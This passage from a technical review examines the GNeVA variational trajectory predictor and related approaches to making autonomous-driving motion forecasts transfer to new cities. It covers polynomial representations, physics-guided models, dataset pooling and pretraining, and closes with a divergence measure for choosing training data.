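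This much is an ordinary Gaussian mixture. A conventional network would output one value for each μ_c and Λ_c, but GNeVA outputs a probability distribution over them:

Λ_c ~ W(V_c, ν_c)

μ_c | Λ_c ~ N(η_c, (β_c Λ_c)⁻¹)

W is the Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over precision matrices, and the two lines together form a Normal-Wishart distribution. It has four parameters for each component:

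| Symbol | Meaning | Module that computes it |
|---|---|---|
| η_c | Best estimate of the component's centre | Context attention |
| β_c | Strength of belief in that centre | Context attention |
| V_c | Scale matrix, which sets the shape of the spread | Interaction attention |
| ν_c | Strength of belief in that spread | Interaction attention |

The average precision under this distribution is ν_c × V_c. The model also has a prior of the same form, with parameters η_0, β_0, V_0 and ν_0, which the model learns during training and then keeps fixed for every scene. The variational posterior is the distribution that the attention modules compute for a particular scene.

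To predict a goal, GNeVA averages over all possible values of μ_c and Λ_c. The Normal-Wishart form makes it possible to do this with a formula instead of repeated sampling:

p(g) ≈ Σ w_c × t(g)

Here w_c is the weight of component c, and t is a Student-t distribution with centre η_c, ν_c − 1 degrees of freedom and scale matrix

(β_c + 1) / (β_c × (ν_c − 1)) × V_c⁻¹.

A Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian but gives more probability to points far from the centre, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. Both rows of this invented example have an average precision of 0.25 in every direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 metres, and they differ only in the strength of belief.

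| Belief | β_c | ν_c | Range that contains 95% of goals, in any one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 101 | ±4.0 m |
| Weak | 1 | 5 | ±8.8 m |

If the centre and the spread were known exactly, the range would be ±3.9 metres. The extra width represents epistemic uncertainty, which a conventional mixture leaves out. The values that GNeVA's networks output for β_c and ν_c determine whether it widens its forecasts in the right scenes.

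### Weights, goals and paths

During training, the recorded goal shows which components explain it well. Let L_c be the expected log-likelihood of that goal under component c. The share of the goal that belongs to component c is then

q_c = π_c × exp(L_c) / Σ π_i × exp(L_i).

Equation 7 in the paper leaves out the exponentials, which would reverse the result. If two components have equal π, and one fits the recorded goal well (L = −2) while the other fits it badly (L = −8), the better one gets a share of 99.8 percent with the exponentials but only 20 percent (−2 / −10) without them. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because the supplement derives log q_c, which leads to the correct formula, and Lu and colleagues also write the rule in logarithms on their conference poster. The paper's formula for the final error has a similar slip, as it omits the squares.

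The model's code could confirm this. The paper describes the code as open source, but in November 2025 the official repository, *GNeVA* by Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), contained only a "Coming soon" notice. The missing code also makes the results harder to replicate.

In a talk on the model, Lu and colleagues describe training as two alternating steps. The first computes the shares q_c for a batch of recordings. The second adjusts the networks to raise the evidence lower bound, the same kind of objective used to train a CVAE.

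At prediction time there is no recorded goal, so the model cannot compute q_c. Instead, a separate small network, trained to reproduce the shares from training, estimates the weights w_c from the scene. GNeVA then evaluates the probability of many candidate locations and selects goals by non-maximum suppression, treating two candidates as duplicates if circles with a two-metre radius around them overlap. The selected goals are therefore at least four metres apart, so two goals side by side in neighbouring lanes usually can't both be selected.

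The last network predicts the path from one goal and the context features. As in TNT, it trains on the true end points, separately from the rest of the model.

### What the map can affect

Lu and colleagues build into the two attention modules the causal assumption that the map and the traffic together determine where a driver will probably end up, but only the traffic's recent movements determine how uncertain that is. They argue that uncertainty comes from things that change, and the map does not change during a three-second forecast. They also want to avoid spurious correlations. If the roundabouts in the training data happened to be congested, a network that received the map might learn to predict high uncertainty at every roundabout.

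Equation 6 in the paper contradicts this by making the precision depend on s, the symbol for the map and other static surroundings. This too looks like a misprint, because the text beside it makes the precision depend on traffic history alone. The poster and slides state the same rule, as does the supplement, which describes removing the map from the interaction module.

The assumption itself is doubtful. Suppose a car approaches a junction at ten metres per second with no other traffic nearby. If the junction is open, nearly every driver keeps going and is about 30 metres further on after three seconds. If a wall hides the side road, some drivers keep going and others brake almost to a stop, so the end points might be anywhere from 12 to 30 metres ahead. The wall makes drivers' behaviour more varied even though it is static. But the recorded tracks are the same at both junctions, so GNeVA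 has to use the same V_c and ν_c for both, even if its map includes the wall.

Bends cause a related problem. Uncertainty about a car's speed spreads its likely end points along the lane. On a straight road, the lane runs in the direction the car is pointing, but after a right-angle bend it runs perpendicular to the car's current heading. Without the map, the interaction module can only infer the lane's direction from the tracks of other vehicles, and there may not be any.

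GNeVA can partly compensate, because the map still affects the centres and weights of the components. At the blind junction, it could place one component 12 metres ahead, another at 20 and a third at 30. The map also affects β_c, which scales each component's spread without changing its shape. So the assumption restricts the shape of each component, but the map can still widen or narrow the forecast as a whole.

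One of the paper's experiments illustrates this. Lu and colleagues took a scene at a roundabout and removed all lanes beyond a certain distance from the target vehicle, keeping the traffic unchanged. With no map, the predicted goals clustered around the track of the vehicle ahead. With five metres of map they spread out, and with ten metres they drew together again. The researchers explain that the model could now detect the shape of the lane ahead, which reduced the uncertainty. The map therefore affected how uncertain the forecast was. The researchers did not train a version of GNeVA without the restriction, so there is no direct evidence that the restriction helps on unfamiliar roads.

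### Accuracy on familiar data

On standard benchmarks, GNeVA is about as accurate as the models in the paper's comparison. The table gives the best-of-six errors in metres on the validation data.

| Dataset | Model | Average error | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | TPCN | 0.73 | 1.15 | 11% |
| Argoverse | mmTrans | 0.71 | 1.15 | 11% |
| Argoverse | LaneGCN | 0.71 | 1.08 | – |
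| Argoverse | GNeVA | 0.78 | 1.06 | 10% |
| INTERACTION | DESIRE | 0.32 | 0.88 | – |
| INTERACTION | MultiPath | 0.30 | 0.99 | – |
| INTERACTION | TNT | 0.21 | 0.67 | – |
| INTERACTION | GNeVA | 0.25 | 0.64 | – |

GNeVA has the lowest final error on both datasets, but its average error is the highest on Argoverse and higher than TNT's on INTERACTION. This suggests that it predicts goals well but that the network that completes the paths is weaker. The comparison leaves out DenseTNT, whose best final error on Argoverse was about the same as GNeVA's.

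The lead over TNT on INTERACTION is small enough to depend on the settings for goal selection. In the supplement, the final error is 0.64 metres with circles of two metres, but 0.69 metres with circles of 1.5 metres and 0.67 with circles of 2.5 metres. Allowing the circles to overlap by 25 percent also raises it to 0.67 metres, the same as TNT's. These figures appear to come from the INTERACTION validation data, because the final error at the chosen settings matches the main result. If so, the researchers chose the settings on the same data they used to compare the models. The average error at those settings is 0.30 metres in the supplement but 0.25 in the main table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

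### The transfer results, recalculated

Lu and colleagues tested how well GNeVA generalises between INTERACTION's intersections and roundabouts, and between INTERACTION and Argoverse. For each pair, they trained it on one and tested it on the other, in both directions. The next table, calculated from their average errors, shows each model's drop in performance from its own training conditions and its gap to a GNeVA model trained on the test conditions.

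| Trained on | Tested on | Average error | Drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Roundabouts | 0.61 m | 0.05 m (9%) | 0.17 m (39%) |
| Roundabouts | Intersections | 0.56 m | 0.12 m (27%) | 0.00 m (0%) |
| INTERACTION | Argoverse | 0.92 m | 0.67 m (268%) | 0.14 m (18%) |
| Argoverse | INTERACTION | 0.37 m | −0.41 m (−53%) | 0.12 m (48%) |

The paper reports that the model trained on intersections performs about 8 percent worse on roundabouts, and concludes that its performance on the two is similar. But roundabouts are easier for a model trained on them, with an error of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.56 metres for a model trained and tested on intersections. On roundabouts, the transferred model's error is 39 percent higher than that of the model trained there. Its final error is 44 percent higher, at 1.56 metres compared with 1.08.

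In the other direction, the model trained on roundabouts did as well at intersections as the model trained there, with a slightly lower final error (1.39 metres against 1.41). However, the intersection model is a weak reference for judging transfer. GNeVA trained on the whole INTERACTION dataset had an average error of only 0.31 metres at intersections and 0.32 at roundabouts. One likely reason for the gap is that each type of road alone supplied too little training data. If so, the two models scored equally at intersections partly because both were undertrained.

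Lu and colleagues use the gap to compare transfer between datasets, and claim that GNeVA loses more accuracy going from INTERACTION to Argoverse than in the opposite direction. This is narrowly true in metres, where the average error rises by 0.14 against 0.12 and the final error by 0.28 against 0.27. In percentages, the opposite is true, as the average error rises by 18 percent against 48 and the final error by 26 percent against 42.

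Both versions are valid. Metres are more useful to a planner, because a position error of 14 centimetres matters about as much on any road. Percentages are better for judging how much a model would gain from local data, because they take into account how low the error could have been. The paper attributes its result to the greater diversity of Argoverse, which should make it a better training set. However, a difference of one or two centimetres is too small to support that explanation, and the percentages support the opposite conclusion. The datasets also differ in the length of the history, which is two seconds in Argoverse and one in INTERACTION, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with roads or drivers.

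The main text tests transfer only for GNeVA, and the supplement adds only the map-range experiment and the settings for goal selection. A simpler goal-based predictor might have lost just as little accuracy, or less. The paper doesn't test GNeVA without the Normal-Wishart distribution, so we can't tell from the results whether that distribution contributes anything. It also doesn't give the value of C, the number of components.

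### Interpreting the goal distribution

The evidence for interpretability consists of six scenes that Lu and colleagues selected from INTERACTION's test data, three from familiar locations and three from locations not in the training data.

On a familiar motorway ramp, the distribution keeps the target vehicle on the ramp. On an unfamiliar one, it has two peaks in neighbouring lanes, which the researchers interpret as the vehicle either finishing its current lane change or making another. At the entrance to a familiar roundabout, one peak lies behind the stop line and another inside the roundabout, so an engineer can see that the driver might yield or enter. At an unfamiliar intersection, the distribution follows the only left-turn exit, and the car is clearly pointing that way.

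The results in the other two scenes are less convincing. At a familiar intersection, the distribution has three clusters. One represents going straight and one represents turning left into the outer lane, but the third covers both going straight and turning left into the inner lane. This conflicts with the idea that each component represents one intention. The last scene is a roundabout much smaller than those in the training data, and the model finds only the path to the nearest exit. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs improvement on road shapes that are rare in the training data.

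The small roundabout is also where a planner would most need a warning. A model that accounts for the limits of its training data should spread its probability widely there, but the forecast was too narrow. Six scenes are too few to show how often this happens or how often the distribution is sensible. A better test would be to have engineers name the plausible exits in a few hundred randomly chosen scenes, then count how often the model gives each one a reasonable probability.

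### Why the posterior network can fail

Lu and colleagues criticise conventional mixtures because their networks output point estimates optimised for familiar data. GNeVA shifts this problem to its attention modules, which compute η_c, β_c, V_c and ν_c using weights that each have a single trained value. On an unfamiliar scene, these modules can output a wrong centre with high confidence. The researchers acknowledge this when they discuss the loss of accuracy on Argoverse, suggesting that the network may have failed to learn a mapping from scenes to posterior parameters that generalises well enough.

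GNeVA's context module could, for example, learn the shortcut of predicting a right turn for every slowing car, and place its main components on the road to the right. Averaging over μ_c would widen each cluster by a few metres, but the model would still assign almost no probability to the road straight ahead.

A textbook Normal-Wishart model behaves differently because its parameters β and ν increase with each observation. If it describes the goals at one particular junction, every recorded right turn adds one to β and ν for the right-turn component. Both are large after 500 recordings. At a junction without any recordings, they keep their prior values, so the forecast is automatically wide.

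GNeVA does not count observations in this way, as its training objective shows. In the evidence lower bound, the reconstruction term favours a large β_c, while the penalty for leaving the prior favours a value close to β_0. Setting the derivative with respect to β_c to zero gives the best value for a recording:

β_c = β_0 + q_c

The share q_c is between 0 and 1, so β_c should exceed its prior value by at most one. The same calculation gives ν_c = ν_0 + q_c. If training contains many similar scenes, q_c is their average share, which is still at most one. The best values of β_c and ν_c are therefore the same whether the training data contains ten such junctions or ten thousand. In the invented example, β_c was 100 for a strong belief and 1 for a weak one, but this objective does not train the network to distinguish common scenes from rare ones in this way.

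The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, and it applies only to scenes like those in the training data. For other scenes, the objective sets no target for β_c and ν_c, so they could be high or low. GNeVA might still produce wider forecasts in some unfamiliar places, but its design does not ensure this. Wang and colleagues similarly find that current predictors across the field often underestimate uncertainty in novel or complex environments and overestimate it in familiar ones, and that researchers have paid little attention to correcting this.

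### Successors

The most direct successor to GNeVA, by the same first author, is the Sequential Neural Variational Agent (SeNeVA), introduced in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (Lu, Cui and colleagues, 2024). It models the whole path instead of only the goal. Each mixture component describes the vehicle's movement from one time step to the next, and a recurrent latent variable links the steps. SeNeVA keeps the mixture and the separate network that weights the components, but drops two of the ideas that were supposed to help GNeVA generalise. It has no Normal-Wishart distribution, and its covariances depend on features that include the map.

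On INTERACTION's validation data, SeNeVA's average error was 0.20 metres and its final error 0.43, compared with 0.25 and 0.64 for GNeVA. The models differ in too many ways to show that dropping the causal restriction caused the improvement, but dropping it did not prevent the improvement. The SeNeVA paper also reports a test of the weighting network, which the GNeVA paper does not. Adding this network reduced the final error from 0.51 to 0.43 metres, although the test used familiar data. Six components worked best, and the final error was 0.54 metres with either four or 16.

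The SeNeVA paper also tests whether the model's forecasts become more uncertain at unfamiliar locations, using 22,498 test cases, of which 7,898 came from places not in the training data. Entropy was 1.5 percent higher at unfamiliar motorway merges and 0.6 percent higher at unfamiliar roundabouts, but 0.5 percent lower at unfamiliar intersections. An ensemble of simpler networks was even less consistent, with entropy 9 percent higher at unfamiliar roundabouts but 4 percent lower at merges and 18 percent lower at intersections. SeNeVA's differences in average entropy are so small that they are unlikely to identify individual unfamiliar scenes, and the difference at intersections is in the wrong direction. The paper nevertheless presents the result as an ability to recognise unfamiliar data.

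*PhysVarMix* (2025) also uses a variational mixture. Its network takes the encoded scene and predicts a mean path, a covariance and a weight for each mode, and a latent variable adds variation within the mode. The covariance is diagonal, so the model treats errors in different coordinates as independent within a mode. The parameters again come directly from a trained network, so they can fail in the same way on unfamiliar input.

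The latest model in GNeVA's own line replaces the posterior network with a formula, but for a different task. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) generate simulated traffic for testing autonomous vehicles. They describe each driver by four numbers, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. To infer these from a recording, they score the driver's behaviour on each of the four, which gives a vector G, and compute

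q(λ) = N(μ_0 + Σ_0 G, Σ_0),

where λ is the driver's profile and μ_0 and Σ_0 are the mean and covariance of the prior. No trained network computes this posterior, so it cannot fail on unfamiliar input in the way GNeVA's can. However, the covariance is Σ_0 for every driver, and the researchers state explicitly that it does not represent epistemic uncertainty about a particular path. The formula also needs the driver's recorded future to compute G. That is no obstacle in a simulator, where the engineer can choose λ, but a predictor on the road has to work without that future.

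## Choosing inputs, constraints and training data that transfer

Lu and colleagues tried to make GNeVA generalise by restricting which inputs could affect each part of its forecast. Other researchers constrain the form of the inputs and outputs, build the laws of vehicle motion into the network, or keep the network fairly general and choose its training data more carefully. Developers can combine most of these approaches with goals and latent variables, but each takes effort, so it helps to know which ones reduce the error in a new city.

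### Paths and lanes as polynomials

Most predictors receive tracks and lanes as lists of points, which depend on how the data was recorded. Argoverse 2 describes a straight lane by its start and end points alone, while Waymo's maps have points all along it. Track points are also noisy. If one of two positions a tenth of a second apart is off by five centimetres, the car seems to change speed by half a metre per second.

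Yao replaces the lists with polynomials, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points. With control points w_0 to w_N, the curve is

position(τ) = Σ C(N, n) × τⁿ × (1 − τ)^(N − n) × w_n

Here τ runs from 0 at the start of the curve to 1 at its end, N is the degree of the polynomial, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. For a right turn with control points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 10), in metres forward and to the right, the point at τ = 0.5 is 0.25 × (0, 0) + 0.5 × (10, 0) + 0.25 × (10, 10) = (7.5, 2.5). The curve starts at the first control point, bends towards the middle one and ends at the last.

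Six control points replace the 50 positions of a five-second track. A lane needs four control points, and a six-second prediction needs seven. Curves with so few control points cannot reproduce much jitter, so the network has less noise to learn from. Yao fitted polynomials to recorded tracks to check whether the curves can follow the way real cars move. For eight-second vehicle tracks from Waymo, the average error was 3.7 centimetres lengthwise and 1.6 centimetres sideways, far below the error of any predictor. A few tracks deviated by more than a metre, but these were physically implausible recordings.

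The predictor built on this idea, Everything Polynomial (EP), outputs the car's position, velocity and acceleration at three and six seconds ahead. These six quantities and the car's current position determine the seven control points, so every predicted path starts where the car is and continues smoothly.

### Making two datasets comparable

To test EP on unfamiliar data, Yao had to give Argoverse 2 and Waymo the same format and the same task.

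| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Common version |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Prediction scored | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s |
| Lane boundaries | Yes | Not in junctions | Removed |
| Labels for junction lanes | Yes | No | Removed |
| Road users scored per scene | 1 | Up to 8 | 1 |

Waymo's scenes last 9.1 seconds, so after a five-second history only 4.1 seconds remain to predict. The one road user scored in each Waymo scene is chosen effectively at random from those visible throughout, excluding the recording vehicle. This leaves about 200,000 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,000 from Waymo.

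EP has 345,000 parameters, far fewer than the two models it was compared with, Forecast-MAE (about 1.9 million) and QCNet (about 7.6 million). Those two models also differ in what they learn from the other road users in a scene. Forecast-MAE predicts a single path for each of them as a side task, while QCNet predicts six paths for every road user, each from that road user's own viewpoint. EP-F is a version of EP that follows Forecast-MAE's approach, and EP-Q follows QCNet's.

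In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained all four models on Waymo and tested them on Argoverse 2. The table gives the final error of the best of six paths, in metres. The middle column is each model's error on Waymo plus the reported increase.

| Predictor | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 |
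|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

QCNet was the most accurate model on Waymo, but EP-Q was more accurate than QCNet on Argoverse 2. The reversal is clearer in the average error, which on Waymo was 0.34 metres for QCNet and 0.36 for EP-Q, and on Argoverse 2 was 0.70 for QCNet and 0.61 for EP-Q. A developer who chose between them by their Waymo scores would have picked the one that transfers worse.

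It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the polynomials. When the models learned only from the scored road user, the average error rose by 0.31 metres for EP and 0.35 for QCNet. When they learned from all road users, EP's increase fell to 0.25 metres and QCNet's stayed at 0.35. EP-F's final error rose by 0.51 metres, only slightly less than Forecast-MAE's 0.54. The polynomials therefore had a clear benefit only when combined with QCNet's way of using the other road users.

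QCNet was also at a disadvantage because it ran out of memory on Waymo's detailed maps. Yao and colleagues limited it to the 80 nearest map elements, while EP could use 150, and they suggest that this limit may explain QCNet's poor transfer. EP also smooths its input tracks with a filter that relies on noise levels estimated separately for each dataset, which appears to give it a little information about the test data that its rivals lack. No version of EP takes in points instead of polynomials, so the study cannot separate the effect of the polynomials from that of the much smaller network.

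### Did the larger dataset transfer worse?

Yao and colleagues found that models trained on Waymo generalised worse than those trained on Argoverse 2. They had expected the reverse, because Waymo has more than twice as many training scenes. The average error of EP-Q's most probable path fell by 2 percent when the model trained on Argoverse 2 was moved to Waymo, but rose by 78 percent when the model trained on Waymo was moved to Argoverse 2.

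They offer two possible reasons, the first of which is the longer history. Both datasets are weighted towards scenes with turns or sharp braking. If a car in a Waymo scene starts to turn three seconds into the recording, a model with 1.1 seconds of history has to predict the turn, while a model with five seconds already has the start of the turn in its input. Training on the common version of Waymo may therefore involve fewer difficult predictions.

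The other possible explanation is that the datasets differ in noise. Yao estimates that the measured distance to a vehicle 20 metres away is off by about six centimetres in Argoverse 2 and three in Waymo. Learning from noisy tracks and then predicting from clean ones may be easier than the reverse. Yao and colleagues don't choose between the two explanations and call for controlled experiments with known noise levels. One such experiment would be to add artificial noise to Waymo's tracks and retrain the models.

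But much of the puzzle comes from the choice of measure. The 2 and 78 percent drops compare each model's performance with its own performance on familiar data. The gap, which can also be calculated from the paper's figures, compares it with that of an EP-Q model trained on the test dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average error, one path | Drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 1.14 m | −0.02 m (−2%) | 0.32 m (39%) |
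| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 1.46 m | 0.64 m (78%) | 0.30 m (26%) |

Models transfer about equally well in both directions if the gap is measured in metres, and better from Waymo if it is measured as a percentage. The drops differ so much because the common version of Waymo is easier to predict, so models score well on it whichever dataset they were trained on. Forecast-MAE shows the same effect, with a nearly identical drop in both directions but a gap about 0.2 metres smaller when the training data comes from Waymo.

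This comparison is imperfect because the Argoverse 2 models were trained to predict six seconds ahead and the Waymo models only 4.1 seconds. Disappointingly, twice as much data also did little to reduce EP-Q's gap in metres. But the results are poor evidence that training on the larger dataset makes a model generalise worse.

### Building in the laws of motion

EP's curves are smooth, but a smooth curve can still describe a car sliding sideways. The Physics-guided Causal Model (PCM), from *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, makes use of the fact that cars steer in the same way in every city. It starts from the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel:

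rate of change of x = v × cos θ

rate of change of y = v × sin θ

rate of change of θ = v × tan δ / L

rate of change of v = a

The car has position (x, y), heading θ, speed v, acceleration a and steering angle δ, and its axles are a distance L apart. A car moving at ten metres per second, with axles 2.8 metres apart and the wheels turned by five degrees, changes heading by about 18 degrees per second.

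PCM keeps the first two equations and uses six small neural networks, one for each mode, to estimate the turning rate and the acceleration. Following the equations forward from the car's current state gives six rough paths, which attention layers then adjust to the map and the traffic. Because this adjustment comes last, the final paths need not obey the equations. Trajectron++ applies its motion model last, so its output paths must follow that model.

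The other component of PCM is meant to separate map features that stay constant across cities, such as how lanes connect, from those that vary, such as lane width. The network encodes the map as a vector, half of which is reserved for the constant features. During training, it makes one prediction from the full vector and a second with the variable half replaced by random noise. Training penalises the error of both predictions and any difference between them, so the network learns to encode the information useful for prediction in the constant half.

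This procedure doesn't use information about which city a scene comes from. If narrow lanes in the training city nearly always go with slow traffic, using lane width would improve both predictions, so nothing in training would keep it out of the "constant" half, even if the link fails elsewhere. The method limits how much the predictor can take from the map, which may well reduce overfitting, but it can't identify what stays the same in another city. Training on several cities and penalising features that help in only some of them would address the problem more directly.

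The paper tests PCM on new cities in two ways. In one test, the models train on the Pittsburgh part of nuPlan and predict nuScenes scenes from Boston and Singapore. In the other, they train on a tenth of Waymo's scenes and predict nuPlan scenes from four other cities. The table gives the final error, in metres, of the best of six predicted paths after six seconds, averaged over three training runs.

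| Predictor | Pittsburgh to nuScenes | Waymo to nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PCM | 2.21 | 1.95 |
| Wayformer | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| Forecast-MAE | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| AutoBot | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| MTR | 3.24 | 2.13 |
| SMART | 3.59 | 4.08 |

PCM came first in both tests, but its lead over Wayformer shrank from 16 percent to 4 percent, and in the second test their miss rates were almost identical (31.5 and 31.7 percent). The paper suggests that Wayformer and MTR may learn patterns that generalise when they have enough data. However, the amount of data changed little, from about 35,000 scenes in Pittsburgh to about 49,000 in the Waymo sample. Variety changed much more, since the Waymo scenes come from six cities. The test data also changed, so this is only weak evidence that recording in several cities can provide some of the benefit of a built-in constraint.

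The motion equations and the separation of features both make PCM more accurate. In the Pittsburgh test, the average error was 0.85 metres for the full model, 1.01 without the motion equations, 1.03 without the separation of features, and 1.48 without either. With neither part, PCM is much less accurate than Wayformer, whose error was 1.04 metres, and with only one it is about level. For someone who already has a strong predictor, adding the motion equations to Wayformer would be a more useful test. Solving the equations also takes time, and PCM needs 37 milliseconds per prediction compared with Wayformer's 14.

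### Pooling datasets and pretraining

A developer can add recordings from other places instead of changing the network. UniTraj, a software framework from 2024, makes this easier by converting nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo to one format, with two seconds of history and six of future. Messaoud used it to train several predictors on each dataset separately and on all three together. The data, restricted to vehicles, comprised 32,000 samples from nuScenes, 180,000 from Argoverse 2 and 1.8 million from Waymo.

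The nuScenes results are the most informative because they include models trained only on Waymo. The table gives the final error, in metres, of the best of six paths.

| Predictor | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on Waymo | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.62 | 2.90 | 2.24 |
| MTR | 2.33 | 2.52 | 1.81 |
| Forecast-MAE | 2.26 | 2.63 | 1.75 |
| PerReg | 2.50 | 2.51 | 1.76 |
| PerReg+ (with pretraining) | 1.97 | 2.07 | 1.64 |

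Waymo has 56 times as many samples as nuScenes, but every predictor did at least slightly better when trained on nuScenes than on Waymo. Training on the combined datasets was better still, with errors 21 to 33 percent lower than training on Waymo alone. Some of this gain may come from Argoverse 2, but most likely a small amount of local data helps a lot when added to a large general collection. This gives a developer entering a new city a reason to record data there, even if the fleet has already driven far more elsewhere.

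Pooling helped much less on the larger datasets. On Waymo, it changed the final error by at most 3 percent. On Argoverse 2, results ranged from a 14 percent improvement for PerReg to a 2 percent deterioration for AutoBot. Since Waymo makes up about 90 percent of the combined data, pooling added few new examples for the models tested on Waymo.

PerReg+ gets more out of the same recordings through pretraining, which means training a network on an artificial task before the real one. It hides 90 percent of the time steps in the past tracks, 97 percent of those in the future tracks and 75 percent of the map points, and the network has to reconstruct whole tracks and lanes from what is left. The network also learns to match the summary that a second network produces from the complete scene, including the future. Afterwards, PerReg+ freezes most of the network and adjusts only the output layer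 and a small set of additional inputs, called prompts, which vary with the type of scene. This is meant to preserve what the network learned in pretraining.

Pretraining helped most where data was scarce. It lowered the final error, adjusted for the probability of the best path, by 14 percent on nuScenes and 13 percent on Argoverse 2, but by only 2 percent on Waymo. In the transfer from Waymo to nuScenes, the unadjusted final error fell from 2.51 to 2.07 metres. Forecast-MAE, which also uses pretraining, improved only from 2.63 to 2.60 metres, so the method of pretraining and fine-tuning seems to matter a lot.

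The transfer result needs checking. The paper labels the models in this test as trained and fine-tuned on Waymo, but elsewhere it describes pretraining on all three datasets. If the pretraining included nuScenes, the result would not be zero-shot transfer, because PerReg+ had already seen the kind of data it was tested on.

### Predicting which data will transfer

Training a predictor on every available dataset to find the most useful one takes a lot of compute. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* looks for a less compute-intensive way to choose among 24 datasets, which cover city traffic, motorways and pedestrians.

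The researchers train one network on all 24 datasets to summarise each road user's motion and surroundings in 32 numbers. Two further networks have to reconstruct the observed motion and predict the future from these numbers, so the summary must retain what matters for prediction. The researchers then describe each dataset by the mean and covariance of its summaries, and compare datasets by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

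D(target ‖ source)

The source is the training dataset and the target is the test dataset. The divergence is low when the source covers the kinds of scene found in the target, and it depends on which dataset is the source. Suppose a single number described each scene, with the same mean in both datasets but a standard deviation of 1 in the target and 5 in the source. The divergence would be 1.1, and swapping the datasets would raise it to 10.4, because the narrower one covers very little of the wider one. Among the real datasets, the divergence is 358 with Waymo as the source and nuScenes as the target, and 36,602 the other way round.

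To test whether the measure predicts transfer, the researchers trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 pairs. The rank correlation between the divergence and the average error over three seconds was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. The datasets' average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.62, so a good part of the pattern comes from speed.

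A correlation across all the pairs can overstate how good a measure is. Pedestrians cover little ground in three seconds, so errors on pedestrian datasets tend to be small in metres whatever the source. A measure could therefore score well partly by separating easy targets from hard ones. The researchers' other test avoids this problem by choosing one source for each target and comparing it with the best available source.

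| Rule for choosing the source | Among the three best sources | Average error above the best source |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest divergence | 83% of targets | 21% |
| Closest average speed | 38% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 21% | 243% |
| Random choice | 13% | 667% |

The divergence is clearly the best of these rules. Choosing the largest dataset does poorly mostly because of the mix of targets, since that rule means using Waymo even for motorways and university campuses. The poor result is therefore not strong evidence against relying on scale. According to the paper, Waymo, Lyft and Argoverse 2, which are among the largest datasets, are strong sources for many targets.

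The method requires recordings from the new place, but not a predictor trained on them. To imitate the arrival of new datasets, the researchers trained the summarising network without Waymo and two other datasets. It still placed each of the three near the datasets one would expect, such as Waymo near Argoverse. With this network, the divergence is 97 with Waymo as the source for Argoverse 2 and 157 in the opposite direction. The gap calculated from EP-Q's results, in percentage terms, also favours Waymo as the source.

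The 552 pairs come from only 24 trained predictors, so they provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest. The researchers also chose some of the measure's settings by looking at the correlation they report, although the best setting they found would have raised it only from 0.811 to 0.817. All the tests use one predictor design. The selection test covers one source at a time, but developers usually want to know which datasets to combine. Two sources with equally low divergence might contain nearly the same scenes, in which case adding the second would achieve little.

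### Built-in structure or more data

These studies bear on a wider dispute between researchers who want to build knowledge about roads and vehicles into the model and those who expect a general network to learn that knowledge, and more, from enough varied data.

The first argument for structure is the shortage of data. Wang and colleagues point out that high-quality motion data is scarce compared with text and images, and that any dataset covers only a narrow part of what happens on real roads. A motion equation, by contrast, holds even in cities where nobody has collected data. Structure can also make the network smaller, which matters in a vehicle with limited computing power. EP-Q has less than a twentieth of QCNet's parameters and transferred slightly better.

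However, a built-in assumption can be wrong, and more data will not correct it if the model has no way to override it. GNeVA's successor, for example, was more accurate without the rule that the map must not affect the spread of the goals. Built-in structure also tends to look most useful when data is limited. PCM's lead was large after training on one city and small after training on six. SMART, which predicts motion in small steps much as a language model predicts words, finished last of the models in the table. But according to the PCM paper, SMART needs massive amounts of data, and it was trained here on fewer than 50,000 scenes, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform at its intended scale.

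EP's results do not quite fit the expectation that constraints hold a model back as data grows. EP-Q's average error for the best of six paths was 23 percent higher than QCNet's on Argoverse 2, but only 4 percent higher on Waymo, which has more than twice as much data. QCNet's restricted map input may explain part of the smaller gap, but these results show no sign that the polynomials held EP-Q back.

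The evidence for scale also has a weakness, because "more data" can mean more recordings from the same streets or recordings from more places. In Messaoud's results, Waymo's 1.8 million samples were less useful for nuScenes than 32,000 samples from nuScenes itself. Showing that error falls steadily as a training set grows would therefore not settle whether a larger model needs less structure in a new city, if the test scenes came from the same cities as the training data.

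To test how a constraint affects transfer, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same network that differ only in that constraint, such as polynomial inputs or a motion model at the output. They would train both on one city, then two, four and eight, keeping the total number of recordings fixed. They would then hold the cities fixed and increase the number of recordings, and repeat everything with larger networks. They would test every model on the same unseen cities, using a locally trained model as the reference, and train each model several times to measure the effect of chance.

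If the two versions end up with the same gap at eight cities, the constraint only saves data, and its value is the cost of the recordings it replaces. If the constrained version stays ahead, and its lead does not shrink as cities and parameters increase, the constraint contributes something that data on this scale does not. If it falls behind, the constraint excludes behaviour that the unconstrained version has learned to predict. The result may differ between constraints. A limit on how sharply a car can turn should remain valid with any amount of data, while a fixed list of typical manoeuvres probably won't.

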